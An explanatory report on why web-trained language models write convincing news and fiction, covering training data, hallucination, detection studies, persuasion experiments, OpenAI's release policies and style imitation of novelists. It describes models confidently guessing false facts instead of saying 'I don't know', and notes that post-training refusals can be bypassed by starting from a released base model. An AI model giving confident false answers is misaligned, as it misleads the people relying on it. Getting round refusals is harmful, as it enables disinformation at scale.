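# Risks of convincing text generated by web-trained language models

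## How language models learn to write from web text

A large language model is a computer program that assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text and writes by choosing one piece after another. Developers train these models on trillions of words, mostly from public web pages, and the models then produce news reports, stories and computer programs that can pass for human work. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. The risk is that someone could use them to produce misleading text cheaply and in bulk. Text is misleading here if it leads readers to false beliefs about facts, authorship or source, so an accurate article under the name of a reporter who does not exist would count.

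### Predicting the next token

A model reads and writes in tokens, which are usually words or parts of words. *Language Model Behavior* (Chang and Bergen, 2023), a survey of more than 250 studies, gives the example "This is preposterous!", which a model might split into six tokens: "this", "is", "prepo", "ster", "ous" and the exclamation mark. A model's vocabulary usually contains between 30,000 and 250,000 tokens.

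Given some text, the model returns a probability for every token in that vocabulary as the next one. The probability of a whole passage is the product of these steps:

P(w₁, w₂, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

The upright bar means "given". Suppose a news story opens with "Police said on Tuesday" and each word is one token. With invented numbers, the model might give "Police" a probability of 0.002 as the first word, "said" 0.15 after "Police", "on" 0.10 after "Police said", and "Tuesday" 0.20 after all three. Multiplying these gives the whole phrase a probability of 0.000006, or six in a million. Nearly every other string of four words would be far less likely.

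Pretraining, the first stage of training, raises these probabilities for text that people wrote. The model processes a passage from the training data, and at each position the training program checks the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The penalty, or loss, is minus the logarithm of that probability. "Tuesday" had a probability of 0.20, so its loss is 1.61. At 0.90 the loss would have been 0.11, and at 0.01 it would have been 4.61. The average loss over the four words is about 3.0. The program then adjusts the model's parameters (the billions of numbers inside it) slightly to lower the loss, and moves on to more text.

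To write, the model also needs a rule for picking from the list of probabilities. Suppose that after "Police said on" it gives Tuesday 20%, Monday 19%, Wednesday 18%, Thursday 17%, Friday 14%, Saturday 5% and Sunday 4%, with the last 3% spread over everything else. Chang and Bergen describe four common rules:

- Greedy sampling always takes the likeliest token, so every story starts on a Tuesday.
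- Top-k sampling draws at random from the k likeliest. With k = 3, only Tuesday, Monday and Wednesday survive, at 35%, 33% and 32% after rescaling.
- Nucleus sampling keeps the likeliest tokens until their probabilities add up to a chosen total. At 90%, Saturday stays in and Sunday drops out.
- Temperature sampling sharpens or flattens the odds before drawing. At a temperature of 0.5, Tuesday rises to about 25% and Sunday falls to about 1%.

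The program adds the chosen token to the text and runs the model again. Most rules for choosing a token involve a random draw, so the same prompt can produce many different stories.

### Making a corpus out of the web

Most of the training text comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages collected by automated crawlers. In *Measuring What the Crawler Sees*, Paris (2026) lists nine open training collections derived from it and adds that the web portions of the training data for GPT, Llama, Falcon and PaLM also come from it. The crawlers therefore make the first selection, and no later step can recover a page they never fetched.

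Developers often do not make clear what they do with the archive afterwards. Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, audited the documentation of 41 releases of models whose parameters anyone can download. Developers gave the size of the training data for 37 releases, but a sufficient breakdown by subject area for only three and by language for only two. Meta named its data sources and the share of each in its first Llama report, but gave no equivalent breakdown in its later reports.

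Olmo 3, a model family from the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, is a rare exception because the institute published its data as well as its methods. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025, *Olmo 3*) started with 104 Common Crawl snapshots, the last from December 2024, containing 252.6 billion documents. They used simple rules to remove spam and adult sites, pages that were too short or too long, pages full of symbols or repetition, and pages not in English, which left 38.8 billion documents. Two-thirds of these were exact copies of other pages. After the team also removed near-copies and repeated boilerplate such as headers and footers, 9.7 billion documents remained.

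Next came the weighting. A small classifier gave every page a quality score, and it had learned what "quality" meant largely from collections of chatbot conversations and plain-language explanations. The score thus measures how closely a page resembles a helpful answer, which is a different thing from accuracy. None of the steps for web pages checks a claim against anything outside the page. To set the proportions, the team trained many tiny models on different blends, tested them all, and calculated which blend should do best. They also repeated the best-scoring pages: in one example they publish, the bottom 40% of pages disappear and the top 5% appear seven times. The result is a training mix of 5.93 trillion tokens:

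| Source | Tokens | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Web pages from Common Crawl | 4.51 trillion | 76.1% |
| Academic PDFs | 805 billion | 13.6% |
| Program code from GitHub | 409 billion | 6.89% |
| Web pages on mathematics | 152 billion | 2.56% |
| Scientific papers with formula markup | 50.8 billion | 0.86% |
| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 2.51 billion | 0.04% |

News and fiction have no row of their own because they are counted among the web pages. In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) sorted a different cleaned Common Crawl collection of 200 billion tokens by format. Personal blogs made up 22.9% of it, product pages 11.5%, news articles 9.0%, creative writing 1.9%, and documentation, which includes source code, 0.6%. Quality filters change these shares considerably. One, whose recipe Olmo 3's classifier follows, cut news to 3.9% and raised creative writing to 5.4%. Even at 3.9%,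 4.51 trillion tokens of web text would contain about 176 billion tokens of news, or well over a hundred million articles of ordinary length. This estimate is rough because Olmo 3's blend leans towards science and software.

Some of this text now comes from earlier models. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) sampled 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl and corrected for the known error rates of AI-text detectors. They estimate that about 24% of crawlable pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026, up from almost none before 2022. Olmo 3's snapshots stop before most of that growth, but a model trained on a fresh crawl will learn partly from text that older models wrote or edited.

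### Why the output looks like news, fiction or code

News articles report different facts but follow much the same conventions: a place name at the top, the event in the first sentence, an official who "said" something, a quotation, and some background near the end. Learning these conventions lowers a language model's loss on every news article in the corpus, while learning the name of one town's fire chief helps with perhaps two. The form is therefore more useful to learn first, and the training data contains millions of examples of it.

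The same goes for the other genres. In stories, speech alternates between characters, and a character keeps the same name throughout. In programs, every opened bracket closes, a variable keeps its spelling, and a comment usually describes the code that follows it. Models memorise some passages, but memorisation cannot explain most of what they write. Chang and Bergen point out that language allows endless new combinations, so a model has to extend its patterns to sentences that were not in its training data.

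A user can steer what a model writes by supplying the start of the text. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) showed that GPT-3 can often produce more text of the same kind when given a few-shot prompt, which contains a few examples, typically 10 to 100. This requires no change to the model's parameters. If the prompt contains several headlines with their articles and then one more headline, the most likely continuation is another article.

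Political slant also carries over from the prompt to the generated text, so someone who wants partisan text can get it by writing a partisan prompt. In studies that Chang and Bergen review, larger models were more likely to repeat political views from the prompt, and when a prompt cast GPT-3 as a liberal or a conservative, its moral reasoning matched that role.

### Likely is not the same as true

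In the police story, five weekdays are about equally likely to come next, but at most one of them is right. The loss depends on how well the model predicts the next word of a document, not on whether the sentence matches what the police did.

One might hope that a clean enough corpus would solve this. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, prove that it would not. Their argument turns the model into a judge. Take a pile of statements, half of them true and half plausible errors picked at random, and count a statement as accepted if the model gives it more than a certain threshold probability. The share that the model misjudges then sets a floor under how often it will write falsehoods itself:

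error rate ≥ 2 × (share misjudged) − (valid statements ÷ possible errors) − δ

The last term, δ, measures how miscalibrated the model's probabilities are around the threshold, and "Why Language Models Hallucinate" argues that it is small after pretraining. For birthdays the middle term is small too, since each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. A model that misjudged 30% of birthday statements would therefore get a birthday wrong nearly 60% of the time, if not more.

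Birthdays follow no pattern, so knowing a thousand of them does not help a model predict the next. The proof gives a rule of thumb for such facts. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear there exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. It could avoid these errors by answering "I don't know" to everything, or by reciting an error-free corpus word for word, but then it would be a poor model of language.

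A model can still be right about well-documented matters. The same text might name a country's president correctly and make up a deputy mayor's age. Readers may miss such errors because the facts that are easy to check are the ones most likely to be correct.

Real corpora also contain many falsehoods that models can imitate, including pages that people plant on purpose. Chang and Bergen cite work in which larger models were more likely to affirm a conspiracy theory when the prompt raised the subject. Results for everyday misconceptions were less consistent.

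### What post-training changes

A purely pretrained model given the prompt "write a news report about a flood in Leeds" may well continue with a second homework assignment, because sentences like that often appear in homework assignments on the web. Post-training turns the model into an assistant that carries out the request, and developers also use it to teach the model to refuse some requests.

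Ettinger and colleagues did this for Olmo 3 in three steps. They trained the model on example conversations, then on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally by reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers, including mathematical results and programs that a computer can check. For the larger model, the whole stage took about nine days, compared with 47 for everything before it. Many commercial developers also use predicted human preferences as the reward, which favours answers people like.

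The assistant still writes one token at a time, and it starts from what pretraining left in its parameters, including the ability to write news reports and short stories. Post-training does reduce falsehoods, and Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that it especially reduces those involving conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. They explain that confident guessing survives because most of the tests developers use to compare models give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a one-in-four chance of being right would average a quarter of a point by guessing and zero by answering "I don't know". When they asked the chatbot DeepSeek-V3 to give Kalai's birthday only if it knew it, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

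Refusals also have a practical limit because the Olmo 3 release includes the base model from before post-training, and anyone with suitable hardware can start from that version.

### Can readers tell, does it change beliefs, does it reach anyone?

People often quote evidence on one of these questions as if it settled the other two.

Experiments on detecting machine-written text usually show people a text and ask whether a human or a machine wrote it, so random guessing scores 50%. In one study that Chang and Bergen cite, people reached only about 55% even after receiving instructions and examples. Another study found that readers took grammatical text as a sign of a human author, although the human texts were less grammatical than the machine texts. These studies tested models from 2023 or earlier, and there is little reason to think that newer ones are easier to spot.

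Knowing that a machine wrote a text may not protect readers from being persuaded by it. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) had a chatbot argue for letting undocumented immigrants pay the lower, in-state rate of college tuition. They split 5,198 participants into four groups. One group talked to a chatbot that claimed to be human, one talked to a chatbot that said it was an AI, one watched a video of a teacher making the same case, and one watched an unrelated video. Compared with the unrelated video, the two chatbots together moved opinion by 0.36 points on a five-point scale, and the teacher moved it by 0.35. The two chatbots' effects differed by 0.00 points straight afterwards and 0.02 five weeks later, well within the margin of error. The experiment covered only one issue and used conversations rather than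 articles, but it shows that a text can persuade people who know where it came from. Asking readers how persuasive they find a text cannot replace such an experiment, since Chen and colleagues note that these ratings rarely track real changes of opinion.

Reach, the number of real people who see a text, also matters. Following the political scientist John Zaller, Chen and colleagues split persuasion into receiving a message and accepting it, and they observe that almost all research on language models tests only acceptance. Survey experiments deliver the message to every participant, whereas a campaign has to pay for attention. Including that cost, they estimated that chatbot persuasion costs $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional methods, but they judged the traditional methods much easier to scale at the time.

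Counts of AI-written pages do not measure how many people see them either. Visokay and colleagues found that about four-fifths of the growth in such pages came from the web's least-connected sites, which mostly belong to small businesses, local organisations and private individuals. In August 2026, about 27.5% of pages on the least central sites contained AI text, compared with 11.6% on the most central ones. Centrality is based on links from other sites rather than visits, so this breakdown does not show how many people opened the pages.

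## GPT-3 in 2020: its training data and its news articles

People worried about machine-written fake news before GPT-3 existed. In February 2019 OpenAI, the San Francisco company that later made ChatGPT, announced a model called GPT-2 but declined to release it in full. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters and had learned from 8 million web pages, about 40 gigabytes of text. According to OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the developers found these pages by following links from the discussion site Reddit. They kept only links with at least 3 karma, Reddit's score for how well users received a post, and took the score as a sign that somebody had found the page interesting.

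GPT-2 sometimes described fires burning under water, and it usually needed a few tries to produce a good passage. About half of its attempts were reasonable on subjects that the training data covered heavily, such as Brexit or Miley Cyrus, but it could do badly on technical or obscure subjects. OpenAI still feared that people would use it to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, and automate abusive posts, spam and phishing. The company published a much smaller version and withheld the full model, the training data and the training code.

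OpenAI released the larger versions in stages. It released one with 345 million parameters in May 2019, shared the bigger ones with selected partners, and released the full model in November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman et al., 2019) explains that the gaps gave OpenAI time to study the risks and benefits of each size before releasing the next. By November other developers had already released larger models, as OpenAI acknowledged in its *GPT-2 1.5B release*, so withholding the full model delayed public access to models of that size by nine months at most.

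### GPT-3's training mix

GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2, and it needed far more text than Reddit's links could supply. Brown and colleagues took most of it from Common Crawl. They had found that raw or lightly filtered Common Crawl was of lower quality than hand-picked collections, so they filtered it heavily and added four other sources:

| Source | Share of training mix | Tokens available | Passes over the data |
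|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl, filtered | 60% | 410 billion | 0.44 |
| WebText2 (pages linked from Reddit) | 22% | 19 billion | 2.9 |
| Books1 (books from the internet) | 8% | 12 billion | 1.9 |
| Books2 (books from the internet) | 8% | 55 billion | 0.43 |
| English Wikipedia | 3% | 3 billion | 3.4 |

The shares add up to 101% because of rounding. Training ran for 300 billion tokens, which covered only part of Common Crawl but went through Wikipedia more than three times. WebText2, an enlarged version of GPT-2's Reddit collection, made up less than 4% of the available tokens but 22% of those used in training. On average, the model saw a page from WebText2 more than six times as often as a page from Common Crawl. Brown and colleagues accepted that repetition might make the model learn some texts too closely, in exchange for better training text overall. Unlike Olmo 3's mix, this mix has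 no separate source of program code.

The Common Crawl portion started as 45 terabytes of text from monthly crawls between 2016 and 2019, and only 570 gigabytes survived, little more than 1%. Most of the selection depended on a small classifier. The developers trained it to tell a reference set (WebText, Wikipedia and a collection of books) from unfiltered Common Crawl, and it then scored every page by how closely it resembled the reference set. For each page the program drew a random number and kept the page if that number was larger than one minus the score. With the distribution that Brown and colleagues chose, the chance of keeping a page works out as:

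P(keep) = 1 ÷ (2 − score)⁹

A page with a score of 1 was always kept. The chance of being kept was 42% at a score of 0.9, under 3% at 0.5, and about one in 500 at 0. The team used a random draw because it wanted mostly high-scoring pages but also a few that were unlike the reference set. It then removed near-copies, which shrank the datasets by another 10% on average.

Reddit users therefore influenced the mix in two ways. Their votes determined which pages were in WebText2, and helped define which pages the classifier rated as good, which affected the 60% of the mix that came from Common Crawl. But an upvote only shows that somebody liked a link, and people also upvote well-written nonsense.

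### From tweets to news articles

Researchers could get a news story from GPT-2 by typing a plausible first sentence and letting the model continue. This worked less well with GPT-3, because news made up a much smaller part of its training data. GPT-3 often treated the sentence as a tweet and added invented replies and follow-up tweets. This was a sensible prediction, since a lone sentence about an event could open either a tweet or an article.

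Brown and colleagues solved the problem with a few-shot prompt. Given three real news articles followed by the title and subtitle of a fourth, GPT-3 reliably wrote a short article to match. So the training mix affected the output, but a user could undo the effect in a minute by copying three articles from a website. A developer who hoped to prevent fake news by reducing the amount of news in the training data would have to remove a very large share of it.

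### The news test

To test whether people could recognise these articles, the team picked 25 stories from early 2020 on the news site Newser that were not in the training data. Eight versions of GPT-3, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, each wrote five new articles for every title and subtitle. A program picked the one closest in length to the original, so nobody could choose the most convincing by hand. The originals averaged 215 words and the generated articles about 200.

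About 80 people in the United States took the quiz for each model. The team recruited 718 people through a service that keeps a list of reliable online workers, and excluded 97 who failed a check question. Each participant read 25 articles, about half of them human and half generated. The quiz had two versions, and each headline appeared with the human article in one and the generated article in the other. For each article, participants chose one of five answers, from "very likely written by a human" to "very likely written by a machine", with "I don't know" in the middle. The team told them not to look anything up. Accuracy is the share of correct answers, excluding "I don't know" answers.

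A low score could mean that people clicked through without reading. The team therefore ran the same quiz with a deliberately bad control model, which had 160 million parameters, no example articles in its prompt and extra randomness in its choice of words.

| Model | Parameters | Accuracy | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control (deliberately bad) | 160 million | 86% | 83–90% |
| GPT-3 Small | 125 million | 76% | 72–80% |
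| GPT-3 Medium | 350 million | 61% | 58–65% |
| GPT-3 Large | 760 million | 68% | 64–72% |
| GPT-3 XL | 1.3 billion | 62% | 59–65% |
| GPT-3 2.7B | 2.7 billion | 62% | 58–65% |
| GPT-3 6.7B | 6.7 billion | 60% | 56–63% |
| GPT-3 13B | 13 billion | 55% | 52–58% |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 52% | 49–54% |

Accuracy did not fall with every increase in model size (the 760-million-parameter model's articles were easier to spot than the 350-million-parameter model's), but the overall decline is clear, and the interval for the largest model includes 50%. Participants also spent more time on the articles of larger models, so they were trying harder even as their accuracy fell.

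The team also tested longer articles, which leave more room for mistakes that could reveal the machine. It used 12 Reuters world news stories from late 2019, averaging 569 words, and GPT-3 versions averaging 498. Two new groups of about 80 people judged the articles, one for GPT-3 and one for the control model. To encourage closer reading, the team showed each article in three stages, 30 seconds apart, and asked comprehension questions. Accuracy in telling human from machine writing was again 52% for GPT-3, with an interval of 48–57%, and 88% for the control model.

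Detection rates varied widely between articles. The hardest one to spot was about the United Methodist Church splitting over gay marriage, and only 12% of answers identified it as machine-written. It includes a debate, a vote, a membership figure and repeated credits to *The Washington Post*. It also includes a false account of the church's history, in which a tenth of its members left in 1968 to form the Evangelical United Brethren Church. The Evangelical United Brethren actually merged with the Methodists that year, but a reader without a background in church history would have no reason to question the account.

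The article that was easiest to identify as machine-written described a row over the actor Joaquin Phoenix's tuxedo. Only 61% of answers about it were correct, even though the article repeats itself and has the television host Megyn Kelly tell Phoenix "You can change your mind" three times in a row.

### What an accuracy of 52% means

Participants' accuracy of 52% was close to chance, so their answers contained almost no information about whether a person or GPT-3 had written each article. Control participants from the same pool, doing the same task for the same pay, recognised bad machine-written text 86% of the time, which rules out carelessness as the explanation.

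The figure is an average over untrained members of the public, so a few of them could have been good at spotting generated articles. The confidence intervals are also too narrow for a claim about news in general, because they account for chance in who took part but not in which 25 headlines the team picked. Newser mostly condenses other outlets' reporting, and such summaries are probably easier to imitate than a reporter's account from the scene. The Reuters result helps here, although it adds only 12 stories.

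The quiz also differed from ordinary reading in two ways. Participants had an advantage because they knew that some of the articles were machine-generated, which most people scrolling through the news in 2020 would not have suspected. But they could not search for the story elsewhere, which would have settled most cases. GPT-3 was given only a headline, so the details in its articles were guesses. Brown and colleagues name factual errors first among the signs of a generated article, but such errors are hard to spot without looking things up.

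And the quiz did not ask whether anyone believed the articles.

### Stories, recipes and a little training

OpenAI ran the news test on its own model, so an outside replication was valuable. Clark, August and colleagues (2021), in *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, recruited 780 people through Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs and gave each five texts of a little over 100 words. The texts were stories beginning "Once upon a time", local news articles or recipes. Each participant saw only one kind of text, in a mix of human writing and output from either GPT-2 or GPT-3. The prompts for both models contained three human-written examples, as in OpenAI's test.

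| Kind of text | Accuracy on GPT-2 | Accuracy on GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Stories | 62% | 48% |
| News | 57% | 51% |
| Recipes | 55% | 50% |
| All | 57.9% | 49.9% |

Readers' accuracy dropped most on stories, where they did better than chance with GPT-2 but not with GPT-3. They leaned towards "human" throughout. In the GPT-3 groups, about two-thirds of answers were "human", although only half of the texts were. Readers judged a little over a third of GPT-3's texts to be machine-written, and about the same share of the human texts. Their confidence hardly changed between the two models, with about half of the answers being "definitely" human or machine for each.

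Clark and colleagues also asked people for their reasons and sorted 150 of the replies on GPT-3 texts. Nearly half of the points people raised concerned form, such as spelling, grammar and tone, and only a quarter concerned what the text meant. One participant, for example, wrote that AI usually has terrible grammar. But meaning is a better clue than form when a model writes fluently and gets its facts wrong. People also drew opposite conclusions from the same features, taking formal language as a sign of a human writer in one text and of a machine in another.

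The team then tested three short ways of training people on 1,170 new participants. One group read instructions to look for repetition and false statements and to ignore spelling and style. Another did three practice rounds, with the right answer and an explanation after each. A third group compared a human text with a machine text written from the same opening. All three groups did somewhat better than people without training, but accuracy reached only about 55%, and only the practice rounds made a statistically significant difference. That difference was no longer significant when the researchers looked at stories, news or recipes separately. Accuracy improved most on stories, by nearly 9 percentage points, and by only 2 on news.

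Quick training did not help much, but it included only three practice texts. People who have since learned to recognise machine writing had far more practice.

### Credible news that changed few minds

In *All the News That's Fit to Fabricate*, Kreps, McCain and Brundage (2020) ran three experiments with the older GPT-2 to find out whether readers believed the news it generated and whether that news changed their opinions. Brundage worked at OpenAI, which gave the team early access to the model.

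The first experiment used a *New York Times* report on North Korea's protest against the American seizure of a cargo ship. GPT-2 was given the report's first sentence or two and wrote the rest. About 1,500 people, recruited online between July and September 2019, read either the original or one of GPT-2's versions. They rated its credibility on a four-point scale, said whether they would share it, and answered questions about North Korea before and after reading.

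Here the researchers chose the texts by hand, discarding the worst and keeping the most credible, reasoning that a propagandist with decent English would do the same. The results therefore reflect the threat better than they reflect GPT-2's typical output. The selection was not very strict, though. The appendix to *All the News that's Fit to Fabricate* prints the stories that people read, and one of them says that DPRK, the abbreviation of North Korea's official name, stands for the initials of Kim Jong Un's father. Another calls the seized ship the *Cheonan*. The real ship was the *Wise Honest*, but GPT-2 had only the first sentence, which did not name the ship, and it supplied the name of a South Korean warship that sank in 2010. "Cheonan" often appears near "North Korea" and "ship" in the news, so it was a likely word there.

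Readers were largely unable to distinguish GPT-2's stories from human ones. Brookings' *Taking GPT-2 head to head with the New York Times*, a summary of the research, adds that people could notice grammatical and factual errors in a story and still believe it was authentic. This is more worrying than if they had missed the errors, because it suggests that pointing them out would not help much, as real news also contains mistakes and readers are used to forgiving them.

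Reading the stories did little to change people's views on policy, while their party allegiance affected how credible they found a story. In the North Korea experiment, GPT-2 was continuing a factual report and had not been asked to argue for anything, so there was little reason to expect readers to change their minds. Other researchers later ran a harder test with text written to persuade, using propaganda generated by GPT-3. According to the Brookings summary, Russia's Internet Research Agency, which spread misinformation around the 2016 American election, mainly tried to deepen attitudes people already held. A survey that looks for changes of opinion could miss that effect.

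### Can readers tell now?

Most readers still seem unable to tell machine-written text from human writing. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) reviews the recent evidence. Across six experiments with 4,600 participants, people scored 50–52% when judging who or what had written self-descriptions like those in online profiles. On poetry, readers scored 46.6% and also preferred the rhythm of the machine-written poems.

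The most direct recent study of news is *Can Humans Tell?* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026), which collected 2,318 judgments of news passages from 1,054 participants. The machine-written passages came from six language models, ranging from small open ones to GPT-4o. Participants moved a slider from "certainly machine" to "certainly human", and the average positions for human and machine text were almost the same. But about 98% of the passages were machine-written, and a test with so few human passages could easily miss a real difference. The published numbers are also inconsistent. If each participant rated at least five passages, as the paper reports, there should be more than 5,000 judgments. The result agrees with the earlier experiments but adds little evidence.

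Some people can identify machine-written articles very well. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, paid nine freelancers to judge articles from American publications such as *The New York Times* and *National Geographic*, mixed with machine-written articles under the same titles. On a first set of 60 articles, half of them written by GPT-4o, the four freelancers who rarely or never used chatbots for writing caught 57% of the machine-written articles and wrongly flagged about 52% of the human ones. This is close to guessing, yet their average confidence was 4 out of 5. The five who often used chatbots to write or edit caught 93% and wrongly flagged 3%.

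The difference matters even more where machine text is in the minority. If one article in ten is machine-written, the frequent users' flags are right about three times in four. The others' flags are right about one time in nine, which is hardly better than flagging at random.

Only the five frequent users judged the remaining 240 articles, which included some by Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1-pro, and some that the researchers had paraphrased or rewritten to sound more human. The majority verdict of the five was wrong on one of the 300 articles. They noticed words that models overuse, such as "testament" and "crucial", as well as tidy structures and vaguely optimistic endings. They also noticed that human reporters repeat "says", while models often vary it with "notes" or "explains". The less experienced readers took any unusual word as a sign of a machine and good grammar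 as a sign of a human.

There are good reasons not to generalise from these five people. The researchers found the first by chance and then looked for four others with a similar background, so they are not average chatbot users. They were also paid to examine each article and write a paragraph about it, which people don't do in everyday reading. The majority vote also hides how poorly one of them did. This person caught 17% of the o1-pro articles and none of the humanised o1-pro articles, apparently because informal writing seemed human, so a reader who has learned the habits of one generation of models can still fail to detect text from the next.

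People may not learn to detect machine text just by seeing a lot of it. *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (2025) discusses evidence that exposure to a mixture of human and AI text online does not improve detection, and may even make AI text seem more human. The reason may be that people need to know which texts came from a machine in order to learn, and those who scroll past a chatbot's output usually never find out, unlike those who write with one. An experiment in *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025) supports this explanation. In it, 254 native speakers of Czech saw pairs of texts, one by a human and one by GPT-4o, and had to say which was which. Those who were told the right answer after each pair became significantly more accurate, and also better at recognizing when they were unsure.

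The readers in these experiments judged text from models from 2024 or earlier, and the same giveaways may not work on the models of late 2026. Software may be more reliable. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026), Claude Fable 5.2 and a commercial detector agreed on 97.6% of 1,000 new articles, though their agreement does not prove that either is right.

### What OpenAI expected, and why it kept GPT-3 on its own servers

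Brown and colleagues called their news result "a concerning milestone". They listed possible misuses, including misinformation, spam, phishing, fraudulent essays and abuse of legal and government processes, and reasoned that many of these require people who can write well enough. A model that writes well removes that limit, and generating 100 pages with GPT-3 used only about 0.4 kilowatt-hours, or a few cents' worth of electricity.

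OpenAI did not think the danger was immediate. It had been monitoring forums where people discuss misinformation, malware and fraud. After GPT-2's first release, people discussed misuse a good deal, mostly when the media were covering language models, but OpenAI later saw few experiments with misuse and no successful cases. Well-funded groups, including those working for governments, do not discuss their plans in public, so OpenAI consulted professional threat analysts, who had seen no noticeable change in such groups' operations since GPT-2. The analysts thought language models might not be worth a large investment, because nobody had shown convincingly that they were better than existing ways of producing text, and because methods for controlling their output were still crude.

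To show how unreliable output limits misuse, Brown and colleagues imagined a disinformation bot whose posts make sense 99% of the time. At 1,000 posts a day, it would still publish ten incoherent ones, any of which could expose the account. A human would therefore have to read every post first, which would limit the size of the operation. They expected researchers to eventually build more reliable and controllable models, and thought these would interest malicious users more. Post-training has since provided much of that control.

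A weakness of the argument is its assumption that incoherent posts harm whoever publishes them. They would damage a campaign that needs one trusted persona, but a spammer with thousands of disposable accounts may not mind them. The forum evidence is also limited, because people who succeed at fraud have good reason to keep their methods secret.

In June 2020 OpenAI began to offer GPT-3 through an API, which let customers send a prompt and get text back while the model stayed on OpenAI's computers. At first only approved customers could use it. OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for not publishing the model. Sales would help pay for research, and few organisations could afford to run such a large model themselves. OpenAI could also respond to misuse by cutting off a customer, whereas it could not take back a model that people had already downloaded. It drew this last lesson from GPT-2, when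 disinformation had been one of its main concerns.

OpenAI reviewed each application before it could go live and banned harassment, spam, radicalisation, intentional deception and astroturfing (faking grassroots support). Reviewers were most wary of products that let anyone generate large amounts of text from any prompt. They considered a product safer if it limited the length or subject of the text, or if a person checked the output. These rules worked only while customers had no comparable model to turn to, and only if OpenAI noticed what a customer was doing. OpenAI could not easily tell from a request for a news article whether the customer ran a real newspaper or a fake one.

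## Fiction: imitation of published authors and copying from books

Fiction contains few claims that readers can check, so a machine-written story misleads them mainly about who wrote it. In the test by Clark and colleagues, readers could not tell GPT-3's very short stories from human ones, but imitating a well-known novelist is much harder. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) tested whether models could imitate such novelists better than trained writers could.

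### Trained writers against models

The team hired 28 writers from leading American Master of Fine Arts (MFA) programmes in creative writing and paid them $75 a passage. For each of 50 prize-winning authors, including Han Kang, Salman Rushdie and Margaret Atwood, three of the writers each wrote a passage of up to 450 words in that author's style. They worked from 20 sample excerpts, a description of the style and an outline of a real passage by the author, with no time limit. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions.

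In a second condition, the team fine-tuned GPT-4o, meaning they trained the finished model further on a small set of new text. They bought the complete works of 30 living authors, cut them into excerpts and had GPT-4o describe what happens in each one. They then trained a separate copy of the model for each author to turn the descriptions back into the author's text. They left out the passages on which the writers' outlines were based.

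The 28 writers also served as expert readers, but never judged their own work. The other readers were 516 college graduates from an online panel. Readers saw a human passage and a machine passage, without knowing which was which, and picked the better written one. In a separate task, they also saw the author's original passage and picked the closer imitation.

| Readers and question | Prompted models: odds ratio | Machine chosen | Fine-tuned GPT-4o: odds ratio | Machine chosen |
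|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, style | 0.16 | 29% | 8.16 | 74% |
| Experts, quality | 0.13 | 27% | 1.87 | 58% |
| General readers, style | 1.06 | 51% | 16.65 | 80% |
| General readers, quality | 1.82 | 57% | 5.42 | 70% |

The odds ratios look more dramatic than the choices behind them. They divide the odds of picking the machine's passage by the odds of picking the human's, which squares the ordinary odds. If p is the share of choices that went to the machine:

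odds ratio = (p ÷ (1 − p))²

A ratio of 8.16 therefore means that experts chose the machine about three times in four, not eight times in nine. (The percentages for prompted models in the table come from this formula.)

Experts clearly preferred the human passages to those from prompted models, while general readers thought the models' passages were slightly better written. After fine-tuning, both groups preferred the models' passages, partly because fine-tuning had removed clichés and other habits that put the experts off. It also reduced the share of passages flagged by a commercial detector from 97% to 3%.

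The result on style is strong, but the result on quality is weaker for experts, whose 58% has a confidence interval of roughly 52–63%. All the fine-tuned results rest on only 30 machine passages, one per author, and as in the GPT-3 news test, the intervals do not account for chance differences between texts. General readers hardly agreed with each other about which passage was better, so their 70% is an overall preference among people with many different tastes.

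Because the human passages were also imitations, the experiment does not show that readers prefer a model's imitation of Atwood to Atwood's own writing. It also does not show that a model can sustain an author's voice for a whole novel. However, the prompted models date from 2024, and newer ones may satisfy expert readers without fine-tuning.

Fine-tuning a model and generating 100,000 words cost between $25 and $276 per author, with a median of $81. The MFA writers would have charged about $25,000 for a manuscript of that length. Someone who wants to sell imitations of a living author can now get a first draft for far less than a writer would charge, but Chakrabarty and colleagues did not estimate the cost of turning that raw text into a publishable novel.

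### How researchers measure copying

A model that writes convincingly like an author might be repeating the author's sentences. Researchers say a model has memorised a passage if its parameters contain the passage in some form. They cannot read the passage directly from the parameters, so they usually test for extraction, which means getting the model to write the passage out.

Only long matches count as evidence of copying. Two writers could easily both write "two cups on the table", but each additional word makes a coincidence less likely. Cooper (2026) explains in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* that the usual minimum is 50 tokens, or about 37 words.

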